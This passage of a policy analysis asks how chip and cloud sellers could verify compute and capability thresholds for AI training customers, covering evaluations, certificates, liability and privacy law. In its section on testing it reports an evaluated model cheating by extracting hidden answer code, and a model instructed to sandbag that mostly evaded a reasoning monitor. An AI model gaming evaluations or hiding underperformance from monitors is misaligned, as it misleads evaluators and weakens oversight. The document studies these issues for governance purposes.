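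A customer that wants to train a large model needs the fast links, so the provider can't offer it a cap. The provider could instead offer a 90-day permission and stop access when it expires, as any cloud provider can. It could also ask the customer to deposit hashes of its code, data and model snapshots every day. The hashes would reveal no trade secrets, and they would make it harder for the customer to invent a different history later. But somebody would still have to re-run part of the job to check that the records were true, and the customer would have to agree to that in the contract.

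The customer would need newer chips to use Nvidia's attestation service. About 4,400 B200s would supply the same TPP as its 10,000 H100s. The provider could then show an auditor that the chips were genuine and their firmware was unaltered.

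## Can a seller check a capability threshold?

An auditor can use genuine chips and honest records to work out how much computing went into a model, but not what the model can do. That requires testing, and on the day of the sale there is no model to test. A seller that wants to apply a capability threshold therefore has to predict the test result or rely on somebody else's finding.

### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

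Under the American state laws, large developers write capability thresholds into their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model is High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is Critical if, among other things, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

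For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

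Neither definition contains a score, so someone at OpenAI has to judge how many systems are "many" and which ones are well defended. The company sets "indicative thresholds" for some tests, such as 31% on a set of virology questions, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. But a model can meet one threshold and miss another, and OpenAI decides on the level after weighing all the results.

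In the EU, the European Commission can designate a model on grounds other than compute, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These include the model's size, its results on standard tests, how autonomously it works, which tools it can use and how many businesses use it. A supplier can rely on this outside decision more safely than on a company's description of its own product. However, most of the criteria can be assessed only once a model is finished, and some only once it is on the market. The designation also puts the model in a general class, so a supplier couldn't use it to check for a specific capability, such as breaking into a bank's computers.

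### What a supplier could have known about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a model crossing a developer's capability threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In July it gave the same rating to its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It had concluded this the night before, from expert assessments and tests run "over the past few days". It declared Astra Critical on 1 September and began to release the model on 3 September.

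OpenAI did not say in these announcements when it had booked the chips. If they had come from a 90-day order like ours that ended on 7 August, the supplier would have agreed to the sale by 9 May, when even GPT-5.6 Sol was two months from release. The supplier could have known that OpenAI already had a model at the High level, and could reasonably have guessed that the next one would be at least as capable. It could not have found out that a model would reach Critical, even by asking, because OpenAI didn't know yet.

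A contractual duty to update the supplier could still have helped. If it had covered changes in a model's rating, the supplier would have learned of the change on 7 August, before the release.

The 25 days between the first warning and the declaration show how much work the decision took. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But the flaws were old enough that they could have been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one from memory. So OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

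Experts at OpenAI also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system without hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the defences in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, got a less clear result. OpenAI reports that the model solved 86 of Irregular's 226 real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of results are compatible because the targets differed, but a supplier that had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have concluded that Astra was below Critical.

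The technology was also still changing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said on 18 August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. OpenAI restarted the run, which was for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, four days before it announced the rating.

### When the tests disagree

A supplier might hope that waiting for the test results would settle the matter. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a report on GPT-5.6 Sol in June that shows why it may not. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected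 answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If a law had set a threshold at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it by the first method and above it by the other two. METR's usual method makes sense for measuring software work, since a model that steals the answer hasn't done the job. But a tester checking a cybersecurity threshold also wants to know whether the model can steal the answer.

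METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on such evidence is reasonable when a model is far from the threshold, but it would be much less convincing for a model close to it.

The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, and a program called a harness passes information between the game and the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The lowest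 score across both harnesses and all settings for how long the model reasons was 17.5%.

Dangerous-capability tests have the same problem, even though these games don't measure anything dangerous. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Outsiders can also easily misread such scores. Many press reports, including The Next Web's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only the older model's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. A supplier that used the press figures to judge how fast OpenAI's models were improving would have overestimated an already very large jump.

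A model may also score badly on a weapons test because its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. On 60 questions about hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as failures and 90% if they counted as successes. OpenAI had set an indicative threshold of 80% for that test, and it cautiously used the higher score.

A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. This makes a low score harder to trust, although it isn't evidence that Astra hid anything in its real tests, because here it was following instructions. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound, since better prompts, more fine-tuning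 or longer runs might reveal more capability.

So a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a hardened browser under supervision, it can do so, whatever its other scores, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right set-up.

### Can compute or earlier models predict a capability?

A seller might instead try to forecast a planned model's abilities from the size of the order. A model's "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls predictably along a smooth curve as training compute grows. The forecast would work only if ability at a particular task also changed predictably with compute.

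Performance on a specific task often doesn't improve predictably as a model's loss falls. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other tasks, performance got worse as the loss fell, moved up and down, showed no clear trend or suddenly jumped. Sudden jumps are the worst case for a seller, because they can't be predicted from smaller models. Trends could also differ between research groups that had trained models on the same collection of text. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's experiments showed a clean trend and another's showed an irregular one.

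These were ordinary tests of language and reasoning, and Lourie and colleagues allow that better methods may solve the problem. A developer can already predict a model's abilities more reliably than their figure suggests. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research in which models with the same loss had similar abilities if they were trained on the same data. A developer can therefore train a series of small models on the same data and extrapolate the results to a larger one. A seller can't do this because it doesn't know what data the developer will use.

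The best result for predicting capability from compute comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used thousands of models to estimate a ceiling for each test that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute should score below, rather than predicting each model's score. They then checked the ceilings against newer models. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of 98%.

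Like the chip-hour limit, a reliable ceiling might let a seller rule out small orders. There are three problems with using it like that:

- On difficult mathematics, newer models kept breaking through. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling rose from 3% to 94% over the period studied, as training methods improved.
- By design, about 2% of models exceed the ceiling, and a safety law is mostly concerned with the exceptional ones.
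- Zhang and colleagues tested the ceilings over time only at amounts of compute that the older models had already covered. A run larger than any before it, which is what compute thresholds are meant to catch, would be outside that range.

Most of the models were also ones whose parameters anyone can download, and none of the six tests measured a dangerous capability.

Release dates and the results of earlier models may predict a new model's capabilities better than compute does. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods by fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of the best newer ones. Predictions from compute alone had a typical error of 11.9 percentage points. The best method estimated general ability from the release date, then predicted the test score from that estimate, and had a typical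 error of 8.2 points. These error figures are uncertain because the study had only 38 models, few of which were leading models when released.

A seller can forecast a model's capability from its release date without private information, whereas most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. But the forecast is the same for every developer at the frontier, so it can't help a seller tell one customer from another. It also depends on the software used around the model. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that leading models would solve 55% of a set of cybersecurity exercises with simple software and 66% with the best available, and nobody has a formula for converting either figure into a "High" or "Critical" rating.

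Progress between two models from the same company can be uneven, as it was between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. On an internal OpenAI test of breaking through software barriers, Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets and Astra on ten. On a test of predicting how well virus shells assemble, which OpenAI uses as a sign of biological design ability, the two models scored almost the same, with 0.529 for Sol and 0.528 for Astra. Any single estimate of how much better Astra would be in general would have been badly wrong about at least one of these tests.

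Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Our order supplies about 3.1 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. With gains of that size, the resulting model could match one trained without those improvements on 1.5 to 6.2 × 10^26 operations, a range above the American threshold. A seller can still use compute as a first filter, but couldn't determine a model's capability from the order form.

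### A certificate for one version of a model

Instead of predicting, a supplier could ask for a dated statement from an independent evaluator. METR's report comes close to this. It has a date, it identifies what METR tested (the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently one with its refusals removed), and it gives a conclusion about a named threshold. A certificate that suppliers could use would need somewhat more:

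- a hash of the model's parameters
- the tools, harness and reasoning settings used in the tests
- how the evaluator counted refusals and cheating
- a conclusion for each threshold, and whose definition it applies
- an expiry date and a way to withdraw the certificate.

Evaluators' independence is a weak point. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report. METR says they checked only for confidential information and that their review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A supplier would therefore want to receive the evaluator's findings directly, including any that the developer would rather not publish. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors also say that California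 will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Evaluators can also run short of time, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it could not complete all its planned tests of how well people can monitor Astra.

Even a good certificate covers only the model as it was when tested. If the customer in our example brings a certified model and rents 10,000 chips to keep training it, the certificate starts to go out of date as soon as training resumes. The hash would show that the parameters had changed, but not whether the change mattered. A small amount of fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests.

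New tools can make a certificate misleading even though the hash still matches. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added a section to its system card about "dots", agents powered by Astra that run continuously. An evaluator who had tested Astra in short sessions would have learned little about what it could do as a continuously running agent.

The evaluator may also have tested the wrong version. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested several versions of Astra before its release. The highest virology scores came from a version that still refused some questions, and SecureBio excluded those questions when calculating the scores. That is a legitimate way to score the test, but the result may not apply to the public model or to one without refusals. A certificate that listed only "GPT-6 Astra" would not show which version was tested.

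### Designation, or a presumption until someone tests

If a regulator had designated a model, the supplier could look it up and apply the relevant rule without having to interpret tests. Apart from gaps in the public lists, the main problem is that a designation would at most describe the model that a training order starts from. The supplier would also need to know whether the designation still applied after the customer had fine-tuned that model or combined it with another.

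Another option is to treat certain models as above the threshold until someone has tested them. OpenAI did this with Astra, tightening security on 7 August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It also treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and says further laboratory studies may change that. Heim and Koessler would let regulators base precautions on compute in a similar way, provided developers can have them removed if they prove unnecessary.

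A supplier could apply the presumption to any customer that plans to train a model above a set amount of compute or to continue training one already rated High. The exact threshold matters less than what the supplier does when the presumption applies. Suspending our customer's chips for the 25 days that OpenAI needed to reach a decision would lose the provider about $10.8 million, more than a quarter of the value of the order. It would be better to supply the chips on stricter terms. OpenAI's precautions included isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model's parameters and constant monitoring. A cloud provider could apply some of these itself, but they would add to its costs. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors.

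The presumption would miss a small model with an unusual ability. It is also hard to say when the presumption should end, because a failed attack doesn't prove that a model can't succeed. A regulator would have to decide how much testing was enough, and whether every later round of fine-tuning brought the presumption back.

### What a model host can do

A model host, unlike a chip seller, has a finished model to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that customers would be able to use the model through Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS Bedrock. Microsoft and Amazon also rent out chips. Companies like these may provide the computing power to train a model and later host the finished model, when they can learn far more about its capabilities.

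Before offering a model, a host can check the model's hash against a certificate, or run tests with the same tools its customers will have. It can test again when the developer sends an update. If it finds a dangerous ability, it can limit who uses the model or decline to offer it. A chip seller can do none of this, and a cloud provider that rents out chips could do it only if the customer handed over the model.

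The tests cost little compared with a large training run. A full run of ARC-AGI-3 on Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings. OpenAI's browser test took 41 hours with up to 64 AI agents helping, plus expert supervision. A host could afford such tests for a few leading models but not for thousands of small ones. It would still need a way to choose which models to test, and compute is a sensible filter. The host would also need the developer to provide a version without refusals, as OpenAI did for SecureBio, and a developer may not want to give that to a competitor.

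The host checks the model after training, when the developer already has it. OpenAI had to protect Astra inside its own systems weeks before any customer could use it. A developer that keeps a model for internal use, or serves it from its own data centre, never needs an outside host. If a developer publishes the parameters, one host's refusal makes little difference, because people can run the model elsewhere.

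A chip seller is sometimes in nearly the same position as a host. Suppose our customer wants the 10,000 chips only to run a published model that somebody else trained. That model already exists on the day of the sale, and evaluators may have tested it. The seller can ask for its name and hash and look up any results before signing. Those results stay useful as long as the customer doesn't fine-tune the model and runs it with tools similar to those used in the tests.

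## How sure must a seller be, and what may it look at?

Even an accurate check will mostly flag customers below a threshold if very few are above it. In an invented example, a cloud provider has 100,000 customers, and 20 of them are training models above a compute threshold. The provider's check catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags about 1,019 customers in total, of whom 19, or about 2%, are above the threshold.

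Suppose the provider sorts its customers by order size and checks only the 200 largest. If all 20 real cases are among them, the check flags about 21 customers, 19 of them real cases. The check is no more accurate than before, but the provider no longer applies it to 99,800 customers whose orders were probably too small to matter. Sorting adds almost no work because the provider already bills by the chip-hour, so it makes sense to do it first.

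This result is probably too optimistic, though. The 1% error rate was an average over all customers, and most of them run websites or small jobs that are hard to mistake for a large training run. The other 180 large customers include companies with big chatbots, which are much easier to confuse with developers training a large model. The table shows what happens if the check wrongly flags 20% of these 180 customers, and if five of the real cases are outside the largest 200.

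| Whom the provider checks | Real cases flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 19 | 1,000 | 2% |
| The largest 200, 1% wrongly flagged | 19 | 2 | 91% |
| The largest 200, 20% wrongly flagged | 19 | 36 | 35% |
| As above, with five real cases outside the 200 | 14 | 37 | 28% |

The five customers outside the 200 might be fine-tuning a model already close to the threshold, splitting their purchases, or doing most of the training on their own chips. A better classifier wouldn't find them, because the provider never runs it on their jobs.

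How sure the provider must be depends on what it will do next. A 2% chance could justify an email with two questions, but not suspending the customer in our example, which would cost the provider about $430,000 a day.

### Liability for what the seller knows

A legislature could make sellers pay a penalty for supplying a developer that crosses a threshold without making the required disclosures. None of the four threshold laws does this. The legislature would have to decide how much a seller must know before it is liable, and each standard would give sellers different incentives to ask questions or avoid asking them. The predictions in this section are based mostly on those incentives, with some evidence from other industries.

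If a seller is liable only for what it actually knows, it is better off not asking about a buyer's purpose. An honest answer might oblige it to turn down our $39 million order, and it can avoid that risk by leaving the question off its order form. A seller might also carry on after someone has told it about a problem, as Sony and other music companies accused Cox, an American internet provider, of doing. According to Mondaq's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs*, they relied on more than 163,000 notices of copyright infringement and argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for the revenue while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded them $1 billion.

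In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that Cox's knowledge of infringement was not enough to make it liable. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a service provider must intend the infringement, and that a court can find intent only if the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. The decision concerns copyright, so a legislature could still write a stricter rule for compute. If a legislature copied the Court's rule instead, sellers would have almost no duties, because AI chips have many lawful uses.

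Export law also covers a seller that is aware of a high probability. A seller therefore gains nothing by ignoring warning signs, but it can still try to avoid receiving them. It is also unclear what counts as high. In the invented example, the same alert from the same software indicates a 2% chance if the provider checks every customer and perhaps 35% if it checks only the largest ones.

A regulator can reduce the doubt by naming warning signs. In September 2025, for example, BIS warned that it considers a foreign company a diversion risk if an organisation on certain restricted lists owns a significant minority share of it (Dorsey & Whitney, *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions*, 2025). The law firm concluded that companies would have to investigate more carefully. The remote-access rule also treats a missing answer as a warning sign. A rational seller would then question every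 customer that shows a named sign and refuse those whose answers are incomplete.

### Liability for not asking, or regardless of fault

A law could instead require reasonable inquiries. A seller would then be liable for asking nothing when a careful seller would have asked. But sellers wouldn't know what was reasonable until a regulator or court told them, and the largest companies might set the standard. If Microsoft asked every customer above a million chip-hours for a training plan, a small rival that didn't would look careless.

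Sellers would probably collect more information than they needed. If they could also protect themselves by reporting doubtful customers to the government, they would report too many. A provider that reported all 1,019 names from our example would be protected, but officials would have to find the 19 real cases among them.

The strictest option is liability regardless of fault. Suppose the provider makes a 20% profit, or $7.8 million on our order, and the penalty is a fixed $100 million. (Both the profit rate and the penalty are invented.) It should refuse the order if it thinks the chance of a violation is above 7.8%. The start-up that rents 1,000 chips for 30 days would bring in only about $260,000 of profit, so the provider should refuse it if that chance is above 0.26%. A fixed penalty therefore leads providers to refuse small customers first, although they are the least likely to train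 a very large model.

A penalty proportional to the sale would avoid this. The 2024 cloud proposal capped the penalty at twice the transaction's value for all but the smallest sales. With that maximum penalty, the provider would refuse either customer at a 10% chance.

Liability regardless of fault gives a seller a strong reason to look for the best check available rather than the cheapest one a court would accept. But even the best check can't settle what a customer will train later, so the seller can only refuse the sale, charge more, or make the customer promise to cover any penalty. A new developer without much money may be unable to make that promise.

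### A safe harbour

Under a safe harbour, a seller that follows a list of steps is not liable even if its customer later breaks the law. For a compute threshold, the steps might include checking the size of the order, asking for a signed training plan, comparing the plan with the number of chips, and asking again when the order grows.

Companies seem to value this kind of certainty. American copyright law gives internet providers a safe harbour if they follow certain steps. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* predicts that most providers will keep following them, even though the Cox decision made liability much less likely. Chip companies have asked for something similar. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the foundry rule of January 2025, it said it was responding to public requests for more due-diligence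 procedures.

A seller with a safe harbour will usually take only the steps it requires. If those steps are collecting a passport copy and a tax number, the regulator will learn nothing about training. The regulator would have to revise the steps as developers changed their methods, and it should deny protection to a seller that actually knew about a violation.

The 2024 cloud proposal included a partial safe harbour, which exempted providers from identity checks if they had a good programme against abuse. Kelly and Saade (2025), in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, preferred this to the standard checks. They argued that verifying identities mainly at sign-up would not reduce risk enough to justify its high cost, and that providers should manage risk for as long as an account is open. They also wanted a grace period for providers setting up such a programme and a fair procedure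 before the government could withdraw its approval.

Microsoft partly funded their work, and the working group they consulted was mostly cloud providers, so it isn't surprising that they favoured fewer checks at sign-up. Their argument is still good for compute thresholds, because a customer may change its training plan several times during a 90-day rental, even if its identity changes little.

### What happened with banks

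American banks had a legal duty to report large transactions, but Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce it from 1972 to 1985 and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply across the industry, and customers also began to evade the rules more. So the wording of a standard may matter less than whether sellers expect anyone to enforce it.

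Compliance is now expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that it cost financial institutions worldwide $274.1 billion in 2022, though the source, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, sells compliance services and so has some incentive to estimate high. The 2024 federal budget also allocated $229 million to the Treasury office that enforces the rules, including funding for 350 staff.

These totals don't separate the cost of catching criminals from the cost of false alarms. False alarms are probably common, as in our invented example, because money launderers are a small share of bank customers. The totals also leave out the customers that banks turn away. When checking a customer costs more than its account earns, a bank may close the account. Banks have done this to whole groups of customers, such as small money-transfer companies, a practice known as "de-risking". A cloud provider facing a large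 fixed penalty would have the same reason to do it.

Egan and Heim expect a compute scheme to be much cheaper, because it would affect a few customers of a few well-funded providers. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, and a company with that much to spend can also pay for some paperwork. As with the shared register, the argument is weaker if the scheme's threshold is low enough to find split purchases.

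### Secrets, contracts and encryption

To be more certain, a provider has to look more closely at what its customers are doing, and they may object. Allison and Triolo (2024) noted in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that under the 2024 proposal, providers would probably have had to rely on customers for sensitive details, such as how they test their models for weaknesses and whether anyone had broken into their systems. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plans raised concerns about trade secrets and privacy and could "reinforce American dominance".

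Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with each other. The cloud provider would only confirm that the developer had reported. For example, a French laboratory could show the provider a receipt from the European Commission without revealing its training plan. As with a licence, however, a developer could avoid the system by saying it had nothing to report.

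Providers have also promised to limit their own access to customers' content. Amazon promises not to access it without the customer's consent and to disclose it only when the law requires, according to Lu's *Compute Monitoring* (2025). Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it doesn't build back doors. Google's terms are looser and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. A law could override some of these promises, but a provider that wanted to inspect content voluntarily would generally have to change its contracts first.

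Instead of relying on promises, some customers use confidential computing, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer. The hardware isolates and protects data even while the chip is working on them, so the provider's own staff can't read them. The provider can still count the chips and hours used and measure the chips' power draw, so it can keep a running total of the compute used without seeing the code or training data.

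European data-protection law covers information about identifiable people. This includes the home addresses and birth dates of a customer's owners, and can include IP addresses, but mostly excludes a company's chip-hours. A provider needs a legal basis to collect personal data and shouldn't keep more than necessary. Allison and Triolo also thought that American customer checks could give European privacy campaigners a new reason to challenge data transfers to the United States.

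### When a provider acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It generally restricts a private company only if the company searches as the government's agent. Lu's student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* considers when a compute provider would become such an agent.

The Supreme Court has not set a clear test for when a company that conducts a search is acting as the government's agent, and the lower courts use different ones. Some ask whether the government knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or had its own reasons. Others find that a company is an agent if the government compelled the search, or if the company cooperated with the government or performed a public function.

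The closest cases concern images of child sexual abuse. American platforms must report such images when they find them, but the law doesn't require them to search. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google wasn't a government agent when it scanned users' files, because no statute required the scanning. In another case, the court accepted Facebook's statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for monitoring its platform.

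Lu concludes that the 2024 cloud proposal would not have made providers government agents, because they would have had to report only the training runs they knew about. A law that ordered them to inspect training data or models might well make them agents. Providers don't appear to inspect these now, so they would have difficulty claiming that they had started for business reasons.

This limits the choice of liability standard. A duty to report only what the seller knows is the safest constitutionally, but it rewards sellers for knowing little. A duty to make reasonable inquiries deals with that problem but could raise the Fourth Amendment question if the inquiries include opening customers' files. The legislature could probably avoid most of that risk by limiting the inquiries to asking questions and counting chip-hours.

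### Why usage totals may have less protection than content

Even a provider acting for the government conducts a search only if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data have such an expectation, much as people do when they lock a briefcase. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which doesn't create one. The courts haven't settled the question for data in the cloud.

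The Fourth Amendment may not protect usage totals, because under the third-party doctrine people generally lose its protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court distinguished the phone numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business, from what the person says on the call. Lu compares usage logs and compute purchases to the phone numbers, and encrypted code and data to the conversation.

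The Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine after Lu's article appeared. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia had used a "geofence" warrant, which demands data on phones that were near a place at a certain time. On 29 June 2026 the Court held 6–3 that obtaining a person's phone location data from a company is a search, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

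Lu's distinction probably still holds for simple totals. The Court was concerned with records of where a person had been, and a company's monthly chip-hours reveal nothing comparable. Detailed readings of power use and network traffic are harder to classify. They contain no code, but a competitor could learn from them when a laboratory started a large run and how it had arranged its chips. A court could reasonably protect them more than billing records and less than the model itself.

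The government may usually repeat a search that a private company has already done, but it may not go further without a warrant. Two federal appeals courts have found that officials went too far when they opened files that only software had flagged, and two others have allowed it. If a classifier flags a training job and officials then read the customer's code, they learn far more than the flag revealed, so they would be wise to get a warrant first.

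Customers can consent to a search in a contract, but courts disagree about how far a company's standard terms can establish that consent. One court distinguished terms that mentioned law enforcement in passing from terms that made clear the company would actively help law enforcement. A provider that plans to share usage data should therefore say in its terms which data it will share and with whom.

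Lu also considers the First Amendment, which restricts laws that force companies to speak. Courts would probably accept a duty to report facts such as the date and size of a training run. They might be stricter with a duty to judge whether a customer's model could help hackers, since that judgment is partly opinion. This is another reason not to ask chip sellers to apply capability thresholds. Lu argues that forcing a provider to build a back door would also be compelled speech. That claim is more disputable, because some scholars treat such code as a tool rather than as expression.

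### Using billing data only

The usual reply to these objections is that providers don't have to look inside a customer's work. Egan and Heim say their scheme requires no trade-off with privacy, because it uses order and billing details that providers already have. Heim and colleagues would let regulators request high-level usage data but would keep more detailed records confidential unless an investigation or court case required them. They suggest occasional spot checks may be enough for less risky customers.

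This avoids most of the legal problems, but a bill shows only the maximum amount of training the order could have supported. Lu accepts that regulators face a trade-off between what is easy to measure and what best indicates risk.

Billing data are good enough for choosing which customers to question, and a mistake at that stage does the least harm. A chatbot company that the provider questions by mistake can decide what to reveal, perhaps its user numbers rather than its code. The provider should need more evidence than billing data to refuse or suspend a customer.

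### Who bears the cost

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small provider's revenue. Suppose a compliance programme costs $1 million a year, another invented figure. At $1.80 per chip-hour, a provider that keeps 2,000 H100s fully rented earns about $31.5 million a year and would spend 3.2% of it on the programme. A provider that keeps 200,000 fully rented would spend 0.03%.

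Exempting small providers would be a mistake if the law is meant to catch split purchases, because customers that wanted to split an order would go to them. Sharing the work would be better. Kelly and Saade suggest that a large provider could run the checks for its resellers, which typically have a customer's account details but can't see the customer's activity. Heim and colleagues would waive safety rules for customers that use little compute, which would also reduce the work for providers that mostly serve such customers.

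New developers may lose the most, because they have no public record for a provider to check. A provider that wrongly refuses a new company loses the profit on one order, but the company may lose its chance to enter the market. The provider has no reason to count that loss when it decides how cautious to be.

Lists of approved companies can make this worse. According to Holland & Knight, the remote-access rule requires a licence for chips going to the United Arab Emirates unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. A company that isn't on the list has to wait for a licence while its approved competitors can buy.

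A law could reduce the burden by giving providers a deadline for their checks, requiring them to explain a refusal and letting the customer appeal. The provider could also start supplying chips while it checks. Even at the 8-bit peak, our order of 10,000 chips can perform at most about 5 × 10^25 operations in its first 30 days. A new company that had done no earlier training and had no other chips could therefore use the whole order for a month without passing the American threshold.
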